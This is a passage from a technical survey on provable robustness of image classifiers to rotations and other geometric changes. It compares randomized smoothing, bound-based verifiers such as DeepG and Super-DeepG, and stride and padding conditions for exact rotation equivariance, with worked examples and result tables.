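On ImageNet, the smoothed classifier did hardly better under attack than the ordinary one, because pixel noise had lowered its accuracy on unrotated images to 46.2 percent, compared with 74.4 percent for the ordinary network. Less noise costs less accuracy but gives a smaller radius:

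| Pixel noise σ | Accuracy without rotation | Certified accuracy, ±30° |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 55.6% | 9.8% |
| 0.50 | 46.2% | 30.4% |
| 1.00 | 32.2% | 20.0% |

Smoothing therefore provided a proof on ImageNet but little extra protection against the attacks tested. The case for smoothing is much stronger on digits, where the ordinary network failed on most attacked images and the certificate covered nearly all of them.

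The same method covers rescaling. For changes in size of up to 30 percent, certified accuracy was 97.2 percent on digits, 58.8 percent on CIFAR-10 and 26.4 percent on ImageNet. The certificates can also cover several transformations together. When Li and colleagues combined rotations within 30 degrees, brightness changes of up to 20 percent and an arbitrary pixel change of length 0.05, certified accuracy was still 55.2 percent on CIFAR-10 and 26.6 percent on ImageNet. Certifying an ImageNet image took between about 200 and 2,000 seconds, even though the program stops a vote as soon as the radius exceeds the gap and stops checking an image at the first angle that fails.

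### Later methods

*General Lipschitz* (Korzh, Pautov and colleagues, 2023) again adds noise to the parameters of a transformation, and bounds how fast the smoothed score can change as those parameters change. With normal noise and parameters that add, σΦ⁻¹(score) changes by at most 1 for each unit of the parameter. With σ = 30, a score of 0.9 therefore cannot fall to 0.5 within 38.4 units, which agrees with the earlier formula. For transformations that compose by a more complicated rule, a program estimates the worst rate of change numerically. This makes it easier to certify combinations such as brightness with contrast, but the certificate also depends on the accuracy of that estimate.

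On ImageNet, Korzh and colleagues certified 49 percent of images for translations of up to 56 pixels along each axis, compared with 28 percent for TSS. For brightness and blur, the two methods were within one percentage point of each other. But their theorem applies only when two successive applications of a transformation are equivalent to a single one, which excludes interpolated rotation and rescaling.

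Other extensions gave up some performance on rotation to cover more transformations. *GSmooth* (2022) certifies zoom blur and pixelation, which the methods it was compared with did not certify, but reports slightly lower certified accuracy than earlier methods for rotation and rescaling. *DeformRS* (2021) allows each pixel its own displacement, which makes rotation a special case. It certified 60 percent of CIFAR-10 images for displacement fields with a total length of up to two pixels. A rotation moves nearly all of a CIFAR-10 image's 1,024 pixels, so a total length of two pixels covers a rotation of only about 0.27 degrees.

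Some changes have no obvious parameter to randomise. *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* (2026) names TSS as a representative certification method, but points out that explicit geometric parameters cannot describe changes in weather or facial features. It defines such changes with text prompts instead.

Better certificates for pixel noise could also improve those for rotation. The method of Fischer and colleagues needs a strong inner classifier, and in TSS, doubling the radius allows the chosen angles to be about twice as far apart. *Multi-scale Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2023) combines several noise levels with a network that removes noise before classification. On CIFAR-10, it certified 32.9 percent of images at a radius of 1, compared with 24.4 percent for ordinary training on noisy images. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*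 (2026) reports higher certified accuracy and nearly ten times faster certification. The speed comes from replacing the network near each image with a linear approximation, whereas the original theorem holds without any assumption about the network's shape.

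## The case for verification with bounds

Verification with bounds gives a deterministic proof about the deployed network itself, which still runs only once per image. A smoothing certificate instead holds at a stated confidence, for a classifier that votes over many altered copies of each image. In *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations*, Yang, Laurel and colleagues (2022) prefer verification for safety-critical uses such as driving, and add that its certificate holds against any attacker, even one who adapts to the defence.

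The proof also covers the pixel operation the software actually performs, including interpolation. Like TSS, the method rotates the original image only once for each angle, so it doesn't matter that interpolated rotations fail to compose. The network needs no built-in symmetry. But like TSS, the method gives no individual guarantee for an image that someone may already have rotated.

Verification over an interval of angles takes two steps. The first bounds the value of each pixel in the rotated image above and below by simple functions of the angle. The second propagates these bounds through the network and checks that the correct class still has the highest score.

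### One pixel between 40 and 50 degrees

Take again the 3 by 3 image with one bright pixel just right of the centre, and follow the top-right corner pixel as the image rotates counterclockwise by θ. Between 0 and 90 degrees, bilinear interpolation gives it the value

p(θ) = (2 − cos θ − sin θ)(1 − |cos θ − sin θ|).

```
θ        40°     42.5°    45°     47.5°    50°
p(θ)     0.518   0.551    0.586   0.551    0.518
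```

The value peaks sharply at 45 degrees, where the point it is sampled from crosses a line of the pixel grid. The simplest enclosure is the interval from 0.518 to 0.586. A linear enclosure uses two lines, aθ + b below the curve and cθ + d above it. Over this range the best lines are flat, because the curve rises and falls by the same amount, so they are still 0.067 apart.

Splitting the range at 45 degrees makes the bounds much tighter, because the curve is almost straight on each half and fits between two sloping lines about 0.001 apart. A program will not usually split exactly at the peak, but halving a piece still reduces the gap between the lines to about a quarter where the curve is smooth, and to about half around a sharp peak.

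The program also has to prove that its lines hold at every angle. Balunovic, Baader and colleagues introduced a procedure for this in DeepG (2019), and later methods refined it. As Cohen and colleagues describe it, DeepG first samples some angles and finds the line that bounds all the samples with the smallest average gap. With samples at 40, 43, 47 and 50 degrees, the upper line is flat at 0.558, which is too low because none of the samples fell on the peak.

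DeepG next computes a limit on how fast the gap between the line and the pixel value can change. Here the limit is 0.0145 per degree. Every angle in the range is within 2 degrees of a sample, so the value can exceed the line by at most 0.029. Raising the line to 0.587 therefore makes it valid everywhere, and only slightly higher than the true peak. DeepG keeps such corrections small by repeatedly splitting the part of the range where the violation could be largest.

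Some other methods bound each operation in the formula separately, which gives looser bounds overall. Between 40 and 50 degrees, cos θ and sin θ each range from 0.643 to 0.766, so separate bounds allow their sum to range from 1.286 to 1.532. The true sum stays between 1.409 and 1.414, because one term falls as the other rises. DeepG avoids this loss of precision by treating the whole transformation as one function of the angle.

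### From pixel bounds to class scores

Sloping lines have another advantage over intervals inside the network, because they preserve the pixels' shared dependence on the angle. Between 40 and 45 degrees, the corner pixel rises from 0.518 to 0.586 and the top-centre pixel from 0.150 to 0.207. If a filter subtracts the top-centre pixel from the corner, intervals imply that the result could lie anywhere from 0.311 to 0.435, because they allow one pixel to take its highest value while the other takes its lowest. With lines, the two increases mostly cancel, and the result lies between about 0.367 and 0.380.

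A nonlinearity that sets negative values to zero loosens the bounds if its input can be either positive or negative over the range. Otherwise, the bounds stay as tight as before. If the input can range from −1 to 2, for example, the program has to enclose a bent function between straight lines, and at an input of 0 the upper line allows an output of 0.67 where the true output is 0. This looseness builds up from layer to layer. Slower verifiers treat each bend exactly by solving a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers, but this is difficult for large networks.

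If the designer has split the range of angles, the final comparison of score bounds must succeed on every piece. A failed check does not settle whether the label changes. For example, if the correct class's lower bound is 3.1 and a rival's upper bound is 3.4, the label may still be the same at every angle, because the enclosure also contains images that no rotation produces.

### Training a network that is easy to verify

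DeepG solves a separate optimisation problem for each pixel. On Yang and colleagues' computer, it took 19 seconds to certify a handwritten digit against rotations of up to 30 degrees, and 78 seconds to certify a CIFAR-10 photograph against rotations of up to 10 degrees. Such a verifier is too slow to use during training, which processes every image many times.

Yang and colleagues returned to plain intervals and compensated for their looseness by using very narrow pieces. Their verifier is fast because the interpolation weights depend on the transformation and the image size but not on the pixel values, so it can compute the weights once and reuse them for a whole batch of images. It also skips zero weights, which typically make up more than 99 percent of the total.

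They report that their verifier is between 60 and 42,600 times faster than DeepG. The comparison favours it in two ways, since it runs on a graphics processor, which DeepG cannot use, and it verifies networks that they trained for this purpose. Their training minimises

loss = κ ℓ(f(R_θ x), y) + (1 − κ) ℓ(w, y),

where θ is a random angle, y is the correct label and ℓ measures how badly a list of scores fits it. The list w describes the worst case for angles within a small distance of θ: it contains the lower bound on the correct class's score and the upper bounds on all the others. The weight κ falls from 1 to 0.5 during training, so the network first learns to classify and then learns to keep its bounds tight.

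For digits rotated by up to 30 degrees, certified accuracy was 94.2 percent on 10,000 test images. DeepG had certified 86 of 100 images on a network trained on rotated and adversarially altered images. The difference was larger when several changes were combined. With rotations of up to 5 degrees and small changes in size, contrast and brightness, certified accuracy was 92.6 percent, compared with 34 percent for DeepG.

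Yang and colleagues also trained a network to predict a car's steering angle from road images of 66 by 200 pixels, and verified it for rotations of up to 2 degrees. After ordinary training, the bounds allowed any steering angle within a range of 180 degrees and so proved nothing. After certified training, the bounds were on average 5.4 degrees apart. The network with certified training had an average error of 5.4 degrees on unrotated images, compared with 4.9 degrees for the best network without it.

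### Better shapes or narrower pieces

A verifier that uses plain intervals needs an enormous number of pieces. To cover rotations of up to 10 degrees on CIFAR-10, Yang and colleagues' method uses pieces 0.0002 degrees wide, or 100,000 in all. Batten, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation*, instead keep the range whole and improve the shape of the enclosure. They use several lines on each side:

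max_j (a_j θ + b_j) ≤ p(θ) ≤ min_j (c_j θ + d_j).

Between 40 and 50 degrees, two upper lines that meet at the peak closely follow the corner pixel's curve. They halve the area between the bounds without a second run of the verifier. The lower bound stays flat because the highest of several lines can bend only upwards. Batten and colleagues note that their bounds work best for a curve with a single sharp peak, like this one, and help less when the curve has many turns.

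The paper on piecewise linear bounds reports that its method resolves up to 32 percent more cases. In its tests on 50 digits, the largest gain was 32 percentage points. With the same verifier, the share of images verified for a small convolutional network rose from 18 to 50 percent for slight shears and from 0 to 32 percent for small shifts. Splitting the range of transformations nearly eliminated the advantage. For CIFAR-10 images under small rotations and shears, DeepG had certified 54.2 percent. Linear bounds with a more precise verifier reached 65.0 percent and piecewise linear bounds 66.0 percent, so nearly all of the improvement came from the verifier.

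Super-DeepG, which Cohen and colleagues published in April 2026, returns to single lines and computes them fast enough to use many pieces. They prove that the best line must touch at least one sampled point. The program can therefore try each sample as the contact point, compute the best slope from a formula and keep the best result. It does this for all pixels at once on a graphics processor. It also uses a fixed grid of angles instead of DeepG's repeated splitting.

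On digits rotated by up to 30 degrees, with the rotation range split into ten pieces, Batten and colleagues' method certified 91 percent of images and Super-DeepG certified 86 percent. With 60 pieces, Super-DeepG certified 98 percent, every image the network classified correctly. It took 0.40 seconds per image, compared with the 28 seconds reported for Batten and colleagues' method. Narrower pieces worked better here, at least on hardware that can process many of them in parallel.

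The table gives Cohen and colleagues' measurements. The last three rows are for networks with certified training, which were tested on 10,000 images each. The other rows used 100 images. Tiny ImageNet contains small photographs in 200 classes.

| Verifier | Images and range | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepG | Digits, ±30° | 98% | 98% | 211 |
| Super-DeepG | Digits, ±30° | 98% | 98% | 0.40 |
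| DeepG | CIFAR-10, ±10° | 74% | 65% | 2,390 |
| Super-DeepG | CIFAR-10, ±10° | 74% | 65% | 1.9 |
| Super-DeepG | Tiny ImageNet, ±5° | 59% | 18% | 3.7 |
| Yang and colleagues | Digits, ±30° | 99.2% | 94.2% | 0.002 |
| Yang and colleagues | CIFAR-10, ±10° | 80.5% | 63.2% | 1.0 |
| Yang and colleagues | Tiny ImageNet, ±5° | 26.0% | 13.1% | 0.8 |

The speed-up over DeepG, up to 526-fold on digits, again comes partly from running DeepG on a CPU and the faster method on a GPU. Cohen and colleagues also acknowledge that DeepG ran more slowly on their machine than in its original publication.

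The Tiny ImageNet results weaken Yang and colleagues' conclusion that training a network for certification and verifying it with loose bounds works better than applying precise bounds to an ordinary network. For changes in size of up to 2 percent, Super-DeepG certified 36 percent of images on the network without geometric training, while Yang and colleagues certified at most 21.3 percent on theirs, though the two sets of networks may differ in more than their training. For rotation, the sample of 100 images is too small for 18 certified images to show a clear advantage over 13.1 percent. Loose bounds do depend on the special training. On the CIFAR-10 network without it, the fast verifier never exceeded 23 percent, however narrow the pieces.

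All these networks are small by current standards. The digit and CIFAR-10 networks have four and five layers respectively, and about 0.7 million weights each. The larger of Yang and colleagues' two Tiny ImageNet networks has seven layers and about 13 million weights.

### Searching for the worst transformation

GeoRobust can handle much larger networks because it doesn't analyse their inner layers. *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-Scale Neural Networks* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) describes it as a search for the combination of rotation, shift and rescaling that gives the smallest margin. The program evaluates the network at the centre of the range of transformations, divides the range into thirds along each dimension and evaluates the new centres. It then keeps dividing the boxes that seem most likely to contain the minimum. On ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer classifier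 for ImageNet, the search takes a few seconds per image.

If the search finds a transformation that changes the label, the network is certainly not robust on that image. Concluding that the network is robust requires assumptions. If the margin changes at a limited rate with the transformation, the theorem guarantees that the search approaches the true minimum after finitely many evaluations. Wang and colleagues prove such a limit for the interpolated transformation, but for the network they rely on earlier work and do not prove the limit for each classifier. In practice they also cap the number of evaluations, so the search may stop before reaching the minimum.

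GeoRobust estimates the margin's rate of change from the margins it has measured, so that it can give a lower bound whenever it stops. Suppose the margin is 4.0 at 10 degrees and 4.2 at 12 degrees. The measured slope is 0.1 per degree, which suggests the margin stays at or above 4.0 in between. If the true slope could reach 5 per degree, the margin might fall to −0.9 near 11 degrees, and the label would change. DeepG also relies on a limit on the rate of change, but only for pixel values, and it can compute that limit from the interpolation formula.

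The search is therefore a strong test of a particular network, but not a proof. Wang and colleagues used it to compare 18 ImageNet classifiers and found that those with more weights tended to be more robust to geometric changes. Adding layers seemed to help more than making each layer wider.

### When the camera moves

In May 2026, Durand and colleagues extended the piecewise linear method from rotations of a stored image to simulated camera motion. Each pixel's position is a fraction whose denominator depends on the camera's angle. If the denominator reached zero, the position would jump and the limit on the rate of change would fail. For the cameras they modelled, this happens only at turns of 72 degrees or more, so it does not affect the proof for small turns. When the camera also changes position, the geometry is exact only for a flat scene, such as a runway or a traffic sign, because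 in other scenes nearby objects shift against the background.

Networks from a verification competition were tested on camera turns of 0 to 5 degrees. The table gives the percentage of images for which the label was proved to stay correct.

| Camera motion | Digits | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roll about the line of sight | 61% | 69% | 0% |
| Turn up or down | 5% | 10% | 0% |
| Turn left or right | 25% | 7% | 0% |

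Training often includes rotated images, which may explain the higher figures for rolls. For digits and turns to the left or right, the certified share fell from 76 percent for turns of up to 1 degree to 25 percent for up to 5 degrees and zero for up to 10 degrees. Durand and colleagues did not split the range, though doing so might have raised the figures for larger turns. On traffic signs, many proof attempts ran out of time.

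They also examined a classifier that shows pilots whether the runway is visible. It was trained without a robustness objective. They certified 16 percent of its test images for camera shifts of 10 centimetres and 1 percent for rotations of 1 degree. Both movements are tiny; an airliner on approach covers 10 centimetres in less than two milliseconds. Some of the remaining images may also keep their label under these movements, because the enclosure may have been too loose for a proof. But the results provide almost no assurance for this classifier during a real approach.

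Any such proof also depends on how the software fills the areas that the original photograph does not show. For turns of up to 2.5 degrees, Durand and colleagues certified 34 percent of CIFAR-10 images with black padding and 42 percent when they repeated the edge pixels or reflected the image at its border. For turns of up to 5 degrees, they certified 7 percent with black padding, 8 percent with repeated edges and 9 percent with reflection. They attribute the difference to stark borders, which make the images unlike the training data. On traffic signs, reflection made no difference. A certificate for one kind of padding does not apply to another, because each covers a different set of images.

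## Whether stride, pooling and padding keep the guarantee exact

Unlike verification with bounds, which examines a finished network, the architectural guarantee rests on a proof about idealised layers. The proof for p4 convolutions assumes that the filter visits every position, but most image networks skip positions to save computation. A layer with stride 2 moves its filter two pixels at a time, which halves the width of its output. Pooling layers, which replace each small window with its average or largest value, usually use stride 2 as well.

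For example, suppose a layer takes the largest value in each 2 by 2 window, with stride 2, and receives a 3 by 3 image. Only one window fits, at the top left:

```
image x      image rx
1 2 3        3 6 9
4 5 6        2 5 8
7 8 9        1 4 7
```

The output is 5 for x and 6 for rx. The layer does not read the right column of x, but the quarter turn moves that column to the top, where the layer reads part of it.

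### The stride condition

Edixhoven and colleagues work out when this cannot happen by comparing the pixels a layer uses before and after a quarter turn. Let the image be i by i pixels, the window k by k and the stride s. With pixels counted from 0 at the top left, output pixel (x, y) depends on columns sx to sx + k − 1 and rows sy to sy + k − 1. The output is o = ⌊(i − k)/s⌋ + 1 pixels wide, where the brackets mean rounding down.

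A quarter turn moves column x of a grid of width n to row n − 1 − x. Applying this rule to the output and to the input gives two starting rows for the same window:

```
turn the output:   column x becomes row o − 1 − x,
                   whose window starts at image row s(o − 1 − x)
turn the image:    columns sx to sx + k − 1 become
                   rows i − k − sx to i − 1 − sx
```

The layer is equivariant if the two starting rows agree, so s(o − 1) = i − k, or s⌊(i − k)/s⌋ = i − k. This is true exactly when s divides i − k:

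(i − k) mod s = 0.

The remainder is the number of rows and columns that the layer leaves unread at the bottom and right. In the 3 by 3 example it is 1. Reflections lead to the same condition, and a layer with stride 1 always meets it. If a layer adds p pixels of padding on every side, it reads an image of width i + 2p, so the condition becomes

(i + 2p − k) mod s = 0.

With stride 2, adding p pixels of padding to each side never changes whether the windows fit exactly, because the total added, 2p, is even. Some software pads one side more than the other to make the windows fit, which breaks the symmetry even though no pixel is left over.

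*Deep Rotation Equivariant Network* (2017) stated the condition for unpadded layers. *Attentive Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (2020) found that its CIFAR-10 networks were only approximately equivariant for this reason, and replaced the strided convolutions with ordinary ones followed by max pooling. With 2 by 2 pooling windows, this works for even widths such as CIFAR-10's 32 pixels.

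### One more pixel for a ResNet-18

A network is exactly equivariant if every layer meets the condition, so a designer has to track the width through every stride. ResNet-18 usually takes images 224 pixels wide and has five steps with stride 2. At each step, i + 2p − k has to be even, and the table gives its value.

| Step | k, s, p | Starting from 224 | Starting from 225 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 7, 2, 3 | 224 + 6 − 7 = 223 | 225 + 6 − 7 = 224 |
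| Max pooling | 3, 2, 1 | 112 + 2 − 3 = 111 | 113 + 2 − 3 = 112 |
| Second stage | 3, 2, 1 | 56 + 2 − 3 = 55 | 57 + 2 − 3 = 56 |
| Third stage | 3, 2, 1 | 28 + 2 − 3 = 27 | 29 + 2 − 3 = 28 |
| Fourth stage | 3, 2, 1 | 14 + 2 − 3 = 13 | 15 + 2 − 3 = 14 |
| Final width | | 7 | 8 |

Every step fails at 224 pixels and passes at 225. The last three stages also have shortcut connections with 1 by 1 filters, stride 2 and no padding. These give i − 1, the same number as the main path, so they also pass at 225 pixels.

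With a 224-pixel input, the first convolution is not exactly equivariant to quarter turns. Its filters are centred on the even-numbered columns from 0 to 222, and a quarter turn moves column 222 to row 1, so the filters are now centred on pixels that were between the centres before. With 225 pixels, the centres run from 0 to 224, and the turn maps them onto each other.

The width has to be odd before each of the five downsampling steps, so the input width must be one more than a multiple of 32, such as 193, 225 or 257. Increasing the input width from 224 to 225 enlarges the final feature map from 49 positions to 64, so the convolutions there need about 31 percent more computation.

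The extra pixel must also be added in a way that treats all four sides of the image alike. Adding a black column on the right and a black row at the bottom would break the guarantee, because turning the file first puts them next to different edges of the picture. Cropping can break it too. A 225-pixel crop from a 256-pixel file leaves 15 pixels on one side and 16 on the other, so the guarantee covers turns of the crop but not of the file. A file 257 pixels wide avoids this because it leaves 16 pixels on each side.

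*A Data and Compute Efficient Design for Limited-Resources Deep Learning* (2020) likewise used odd-sized inputs, and adjusted strides and padding, to keep MobileNetV2, a compact network, exact under quarter turns. But odd widths do not work for every network. The digit network of Cohen and Welling that Edixhoven and colleagues tested has pooling windows 2 pixels wide, so it is exact at the standard input width of 28 pixels but not at 27 or 29.

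### What networks learn from the misalignment

A network can exploit a misalignment of one pixel, even though neighbouring pixels in a photograph are usually similar. Edixhoven and colleagues showed this by training a very small network to distinguish a single image from a copy of it rotated by 90 degrees. The network had one p4 convolution with a 3 by 3 filter and stride 2, followed by pooling over all positions and orientations. It separated the two images perfectly at 32 by 32 pixels but, as the condition predicts, could not separate them at all at 33 by 33.

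Larger networks also became less equivariant without being explicitly trained to. When a p4 version of ResNet-18 was trained to classify ImageNet photographs at 224 pixels, its equivariance error fell at most depths. In the network's last stage, however, the error rose sharply after 30 epochs and ended higher than in the untrained network.

The results were similar on PatchCamelyon, a set of tissue patches whose orientation carries no information about the label. The equivariance error stayed at exactly zero through the early layers, which have stride 1, but rose during training in the last stage. Edixhoven and colleagues ask whether the network was exploiting unknown biases in the data. But they do not divide the error by the size of the features, so part of the rise may be because the features grew overall.

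Accuracy is a more informative measure. Edixhoven and colleagues created exactly and approximately equivariant versions of the same networks by slightly changing the input size. They trained both versions without adding rotated copies of the images, then tested them on upright images and on images in all four quarter-turn orientations.

| Images | Exact, upright or averaged over turns | Approximate, upright | Approximate, averaged over turns | Ordinary, averaged over turns |
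|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.41% | 94.80% | 79.19% | 52.68% |
| CIFAR-100 | 72.28% | 75.00% | 58.82% | 38.62% |
| ImageNet | 72.55% | 72.48% | 60.01% | 48.10% |
| Flowers | 86.65% | 86.28% | 83.32% | 68.78% |
| Tissue patches | 87.40% | 87.52% | 86.66% | 82.43% |

The exact networks necessarily have the same accuracy in both tests. The approximate CIFAR-10 network's accuracy was only about 74 percent on the three rotated orientations, and its average is higher because it includes the upright images. On tissue patches, the exact and approximate versions differ by about as much as repeated training runs do, presumably because the training patches already show tissue in every orientation.

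On upright CIFAR images, the approximately equivariant networks are more accurate than the exact ones because they can use orientation. Deliberately relaxed networks gain accuracy in much the same way, but here the relaxation results from the image width, and the designer may not know about it.

Edixhoven and colleagues trained an approximately equivariant network and an exactly equivariant one on upright digits, then tested both on sixes and nines turned upside down. The approximate network labelled none of them correctly. The exact network kept its accuracy of 99 percent on sixes and 95 percent on nines, evidently because handwritten sixes and nines differ in more than orientation.

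### Shifts and borders

The stride condition preserves equivariance to quarter turns about the centre of the image. The group p4 also contains translations, and stride limits equivariance to these at any image size. *Generalization capabilities of translationally equivariant neural networks* (2021) explains that a convolution with stride s is an ordinary convolution followed by subsampling, which keeps only every s-th value. The strided convolution is therefore equivariant only to shifts by multiples of s. *Symmetry-preserving neural networks in lattice field theories* (2025) shows that the same holds for pooling. Taking the average or maximum of a window preserves translation equivariance, and only the subsampling breaks it.

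After five strides of 2, the guarantee for shifts covers only multiples of 32 pixels. A rotation-equivariant ResNet-18 with 225-pixel inputs may therefore give a tissue patch the same scores after every quarter turn but different scores if the crop moves by one pixel.

Padding weakens translation equivariance further, even without stride, because it marks where the image ends. Kayhan and van Gemert (2020), in *On Translation Invariance in CNNs*, placed the same small patch at the top left or bottom right of an image. A network with a single 5 by 5 filter, zero padding and global max pooling classified the two positions perfectly, although a translation-invariant network would do no better than chance.

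A filter with one nonzero weight can make the global maximum depend on where a bright pixel lies. Suppose a 3 by 3 filter copies the pixel below and to the right of its centre, and the image is zero except for one pixel of value 1. The filter shifts that pixel one step up and to the left. If the pixel starts near the bottom right, it stays in the frame and the global maximum is 1. If it starts in the top-left corner, it leaves the frame and the maximum is 0.

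A p4 network also applies the filter in its three other orientations. A quarter turn maps the black border onto itself, so equivariance to quarter turns stays exact. But a corner pixel survives in only one of the four orientation channels, a pixel elsewhere on the edge in two, and an interior pixel in all four. The sum over channels is therefore 1, 2 or 4, which shows whether the pixel is at a corner, elsewhere on the edge or in the interior, but not which corner or side it is on. So padding can break p4's translation equivariance without breaking its rotation equivariance.

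Later layers carry this information inwards, since each one lets a feature depend on pixels further away. *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?* (2020) trained a small network to predict positions in an image. The network did better with a one-pixel border of zeros than with none, and better still with a two-pixel border. *Position, Padding and Predictions* (2021) compared several types of padding and found that zeros revealed the most about position. *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (2024) reports that in image generators, too, zeros in a local patch indicate how close the patch is to the border.

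Removing the padding does not help, because filters then apply fewer of their weights to pixels near the edge. With a filter three pixels wide, an edge pixel contributes to one output without padding, two with ordinary padding and three with what Kayhan and van Gemert call full convolution, which adds enough zeros for every weight to reach every pixel. The feature map then grows by two pixels in each such layer. Circular padding, which continues the image from its opposite edge, also treats all pixels equally but joins parts of the scene that are not adjacent.

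*Unveiling The Mask of Position-Information Pattern Through the Mist of Image Features* (2022) criticises a test of full convolution for using black backgrounds, which zero padding matches exactly. It also finds that the tested network was not translation-invariant, and suggests that a network whose features depend on the whole image can gradually encode position. Full convolution may still reduce how much position information leaks into the features, but it doesn't guarantee that none does.

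Edixhoven and colleagues add that padding strongly affected how well their networks handled unfamiliar rotations, and that they could not explain why.

### Blurring, or moving the sampling grid

Blurring a feature map before subsampling is a common way to make a network less sensitive to shifts. A different approach keeps the subsampling exact by letting the image decide which pixels to keep. A row of six pixels, [0, 3, 5, 0, 0, 0], shows the difference. Each method below keeps three values, and the blur replaces each pixel with half its own value plus a quarter of each neighbour's:

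```
                 every second     blurred first       grid through the
                 pixel                                largest value
original         0  5  0          0.75  3.25  0       0  5  0   index 0
moved by 1       0  3  0          0     2.75  1.25    0  5  0   index 1
moved by 2       0  0  5          0     0.75  3.25    0  0  5   index 0
```

A one-pixel shift changes the maximum from 5 to 3 without blur and from 3.25 to 2.75 with blur, so blur reduces the difference but doesn't eliminate it. In the last column, the shift leaves the kept values unchanged, and the index records whether they came from even or odd positions.

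Xu, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Group Equivariant Subsampling*, develop the last method and extend it to rotations and reflections. For a row, their rule is

index = (position of the largest value) mod c,

where c is the subsampling factor. When the row moves by t, the index changes by t modulo c, so the layer always keeps the same features. In a p4 network, the layer looks for the strongest response over all positions and orientations. That response moves and turns with the image, and so does the sampling grid. The layer is then equivariant to the whole of p4, not just to quarter turns about the centre, and the image width no longer has to meet a stride condition.

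One test used autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then reconstruct it. The training images showed shapes only in the top-left quarter, turned by less than 90 degrees. The autoencoder that was exactly p4-equivariant also reconstructed shapes well at all other positions and orientations. A version with ordinary subsampling did not, even though its convolutions were p4-equivariant.

The theorem requires the largest value to be unique. Near a tie, a tiny change in brightness can switch the whole grid, just as it can switch the standard pose in canonicalization. The proof also assumes an unbounded feature map, so zero padding in the convolutions can still let the network detect the border. Edixhoven and colleagues note that the method needs extra computation, and Xu and colleagues leave its use for classification to future work.

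### Keeping fewer orientations

Networks with many filter orientations can also subsample the orientation channels, which reduces the number of weights in later layers. This can also cause aliasing. If four channels hold 1, −1, 1 and −1, keeping every second one gives 1 and 1, the same values as a feature that is equally strong in all directions.

Rahman and Yeh (2025), in *Group Downsampling with Equivariant Anti-Aliasing*, choose which subgroup of orientations to keep and compute a filter that removes patterns the subgroup cannot represent before subsampling. Only the reconstruction is exact. When they reduced 30 orientations to 15, they recovered the filtered features with an error of about 5 × 10⁻¹³, compared with 4.2 for unfiltered features. The method does not guarantee that the filter is equivariant, because the optimisation that produces it only penalises departures from equivariance.

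They tested it on digits, leaving out 2, 4 and 9, whose rotated or mirrored forms can resemble other digits. The table gives accuracy over rotations in steps of 10 degrees, with reflections where the group includes them. All the subsampled networks used the filter.

| Symmetry before | Symmetry kept | Includes quarter turns | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| C_24 | C_24 | yes | 83.5% |
| C_24 | C_12 | yes | 83.6% |
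| C_24 | C_8 | yes | 81.7% |
| C_24 | C_6 | no | 52.2% |
| D_12 | D_12 | yes | 85.0% |
| D_12 | D_6 | no | 57.5% |
| D_12 | D_4 | yes | 84.5% |
| D_12 | D_3 | no | 50.1% |

Reducing the orientations from 24 to 12 cut the number of weights from 323,000 to 194,000 without reducing accuracy. Accuracy collapsed in exactly the three cases where the remaining group lacks the quarter turns. Rahman and Yeh attribute these drops to higher subsampling rates, but the rate alone cannot explain them, because D_4 keeps fewer orientations than D_6 and does far better. The filter raised the accuracy of C_6 by less than two percentage points, too little to make up for the lost symmetry. The tests used small networks, as Rahman and Yeh acknowledge, but someone who reduces the number of orientations should keep a multiple of four.

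### A test for a finished network

A designer can miss a stride in a library function or an uneven border in the preprocessing, so it is worth testing the network that will actually run. The test takes two evaluations:

```
x = random noise at the network's input size
a = scores(x)
b = scores(x after a quarter turn)
error = (largest |a − b|) / (largest |a|)
```

The program should rotate x by rearranging the array, because a general rotation function may interpolate. Noise works better than a photograph as a test input, because neighbouring pixels in a photograph can be similar enough to hide a misalignment. Dropout has to be off, since it randomly switches off features during training. The comparison should use the scores, not just the labels.

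In double precision, rounding alone should give an exact network an error well below 10⁻¹⁰. A larger error that persists when the precision increases means that the guarantee does not hold. A single pass is weaker evidence, because with some weights the misalignment might change the output only slightly. The evidence is stronger if the designer repeats the test with several sets of random weights and several noise images, and compares the result with the stride condition. Running a ResNet-18 at 224 and 225 pixels also shows whether the test is sensitive enough, since it should fail at 224 and pass at 225.

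If the test fails, the program can repeat the comparison after each layer to find the first one with a clear difference, which is the layer to repair. At each layer, it turns the features of x, shifts their orientation channels and subtracts them from the features of the turned image. A separate run should start from the original file instead of the network's input, because an uneven crop can break the symmetry before the first layer. For reflections, the program mirrors x instead of turning it. Translations need their own test, which a network with ordinary strides and zero padding will usually fail even if it passes the others.

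## Whether a small equivariance error amounts to a certificate

A network may fail the quarter-turn test only slightly, and every network on a square pixel grid has some equivariance error at most other angles. A network with such an error can still be certified, but only with a proof that the error stays small compared with the margin at every angle in the range.

### How far the scores may move

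Suppose that, for one image x, no class score changes by more than e over a range of rotations:

|f_j(R_θ x) − f_j(x)| ≤ e for every class j and every θ in the range.

If the margin M(x) is greater than 2e, the label cannot change anywhere in the range. To see why, let c be the predicted class and j any other class. Then

```
f_c(R_θ x) − f_j(R_θ x) ≥ (f_c(x) − e) − (f_j(x) + e)
                        = f_c(x) − f_j(x) − 2e
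                        ≥ M(x) − 2e
                        > 0
```

For example, suppose a tissue patch scores 7.2 for "malignant" and 4.0 for "benign", a margin of 3.2. If e is 1.5, the worst case is 5.7 against 5.5, and the label stays "malignant". If e is 1.7, the worst case is 5.5 against 5.7, so the lemma can't guarantee the label, although the label may still be stable.

The value of e means little without the margin, because multiplying all scores by ten multiplies both e and the margin by ten and changes no label. The lemma's condition can also be stricter than necessary. If a rotation raises every score by 5, then e is 5 but the label does not change. A bound d on how much the difference between any two scores can change gives a sharper condition, M(x) > d.

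If theory could supply a bound e that held for every image, certifying an image would take far less computation than smoothing or verification. The program would run the network once and issue the certificate if the margin exceeded 2e. This would work even for an image that someone had already rotated. The scores of the received image and the unseen original would differ by at most e, so a margin above 2e on the received image would guarantee that both have the same label.

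### A bound for one steerable layer

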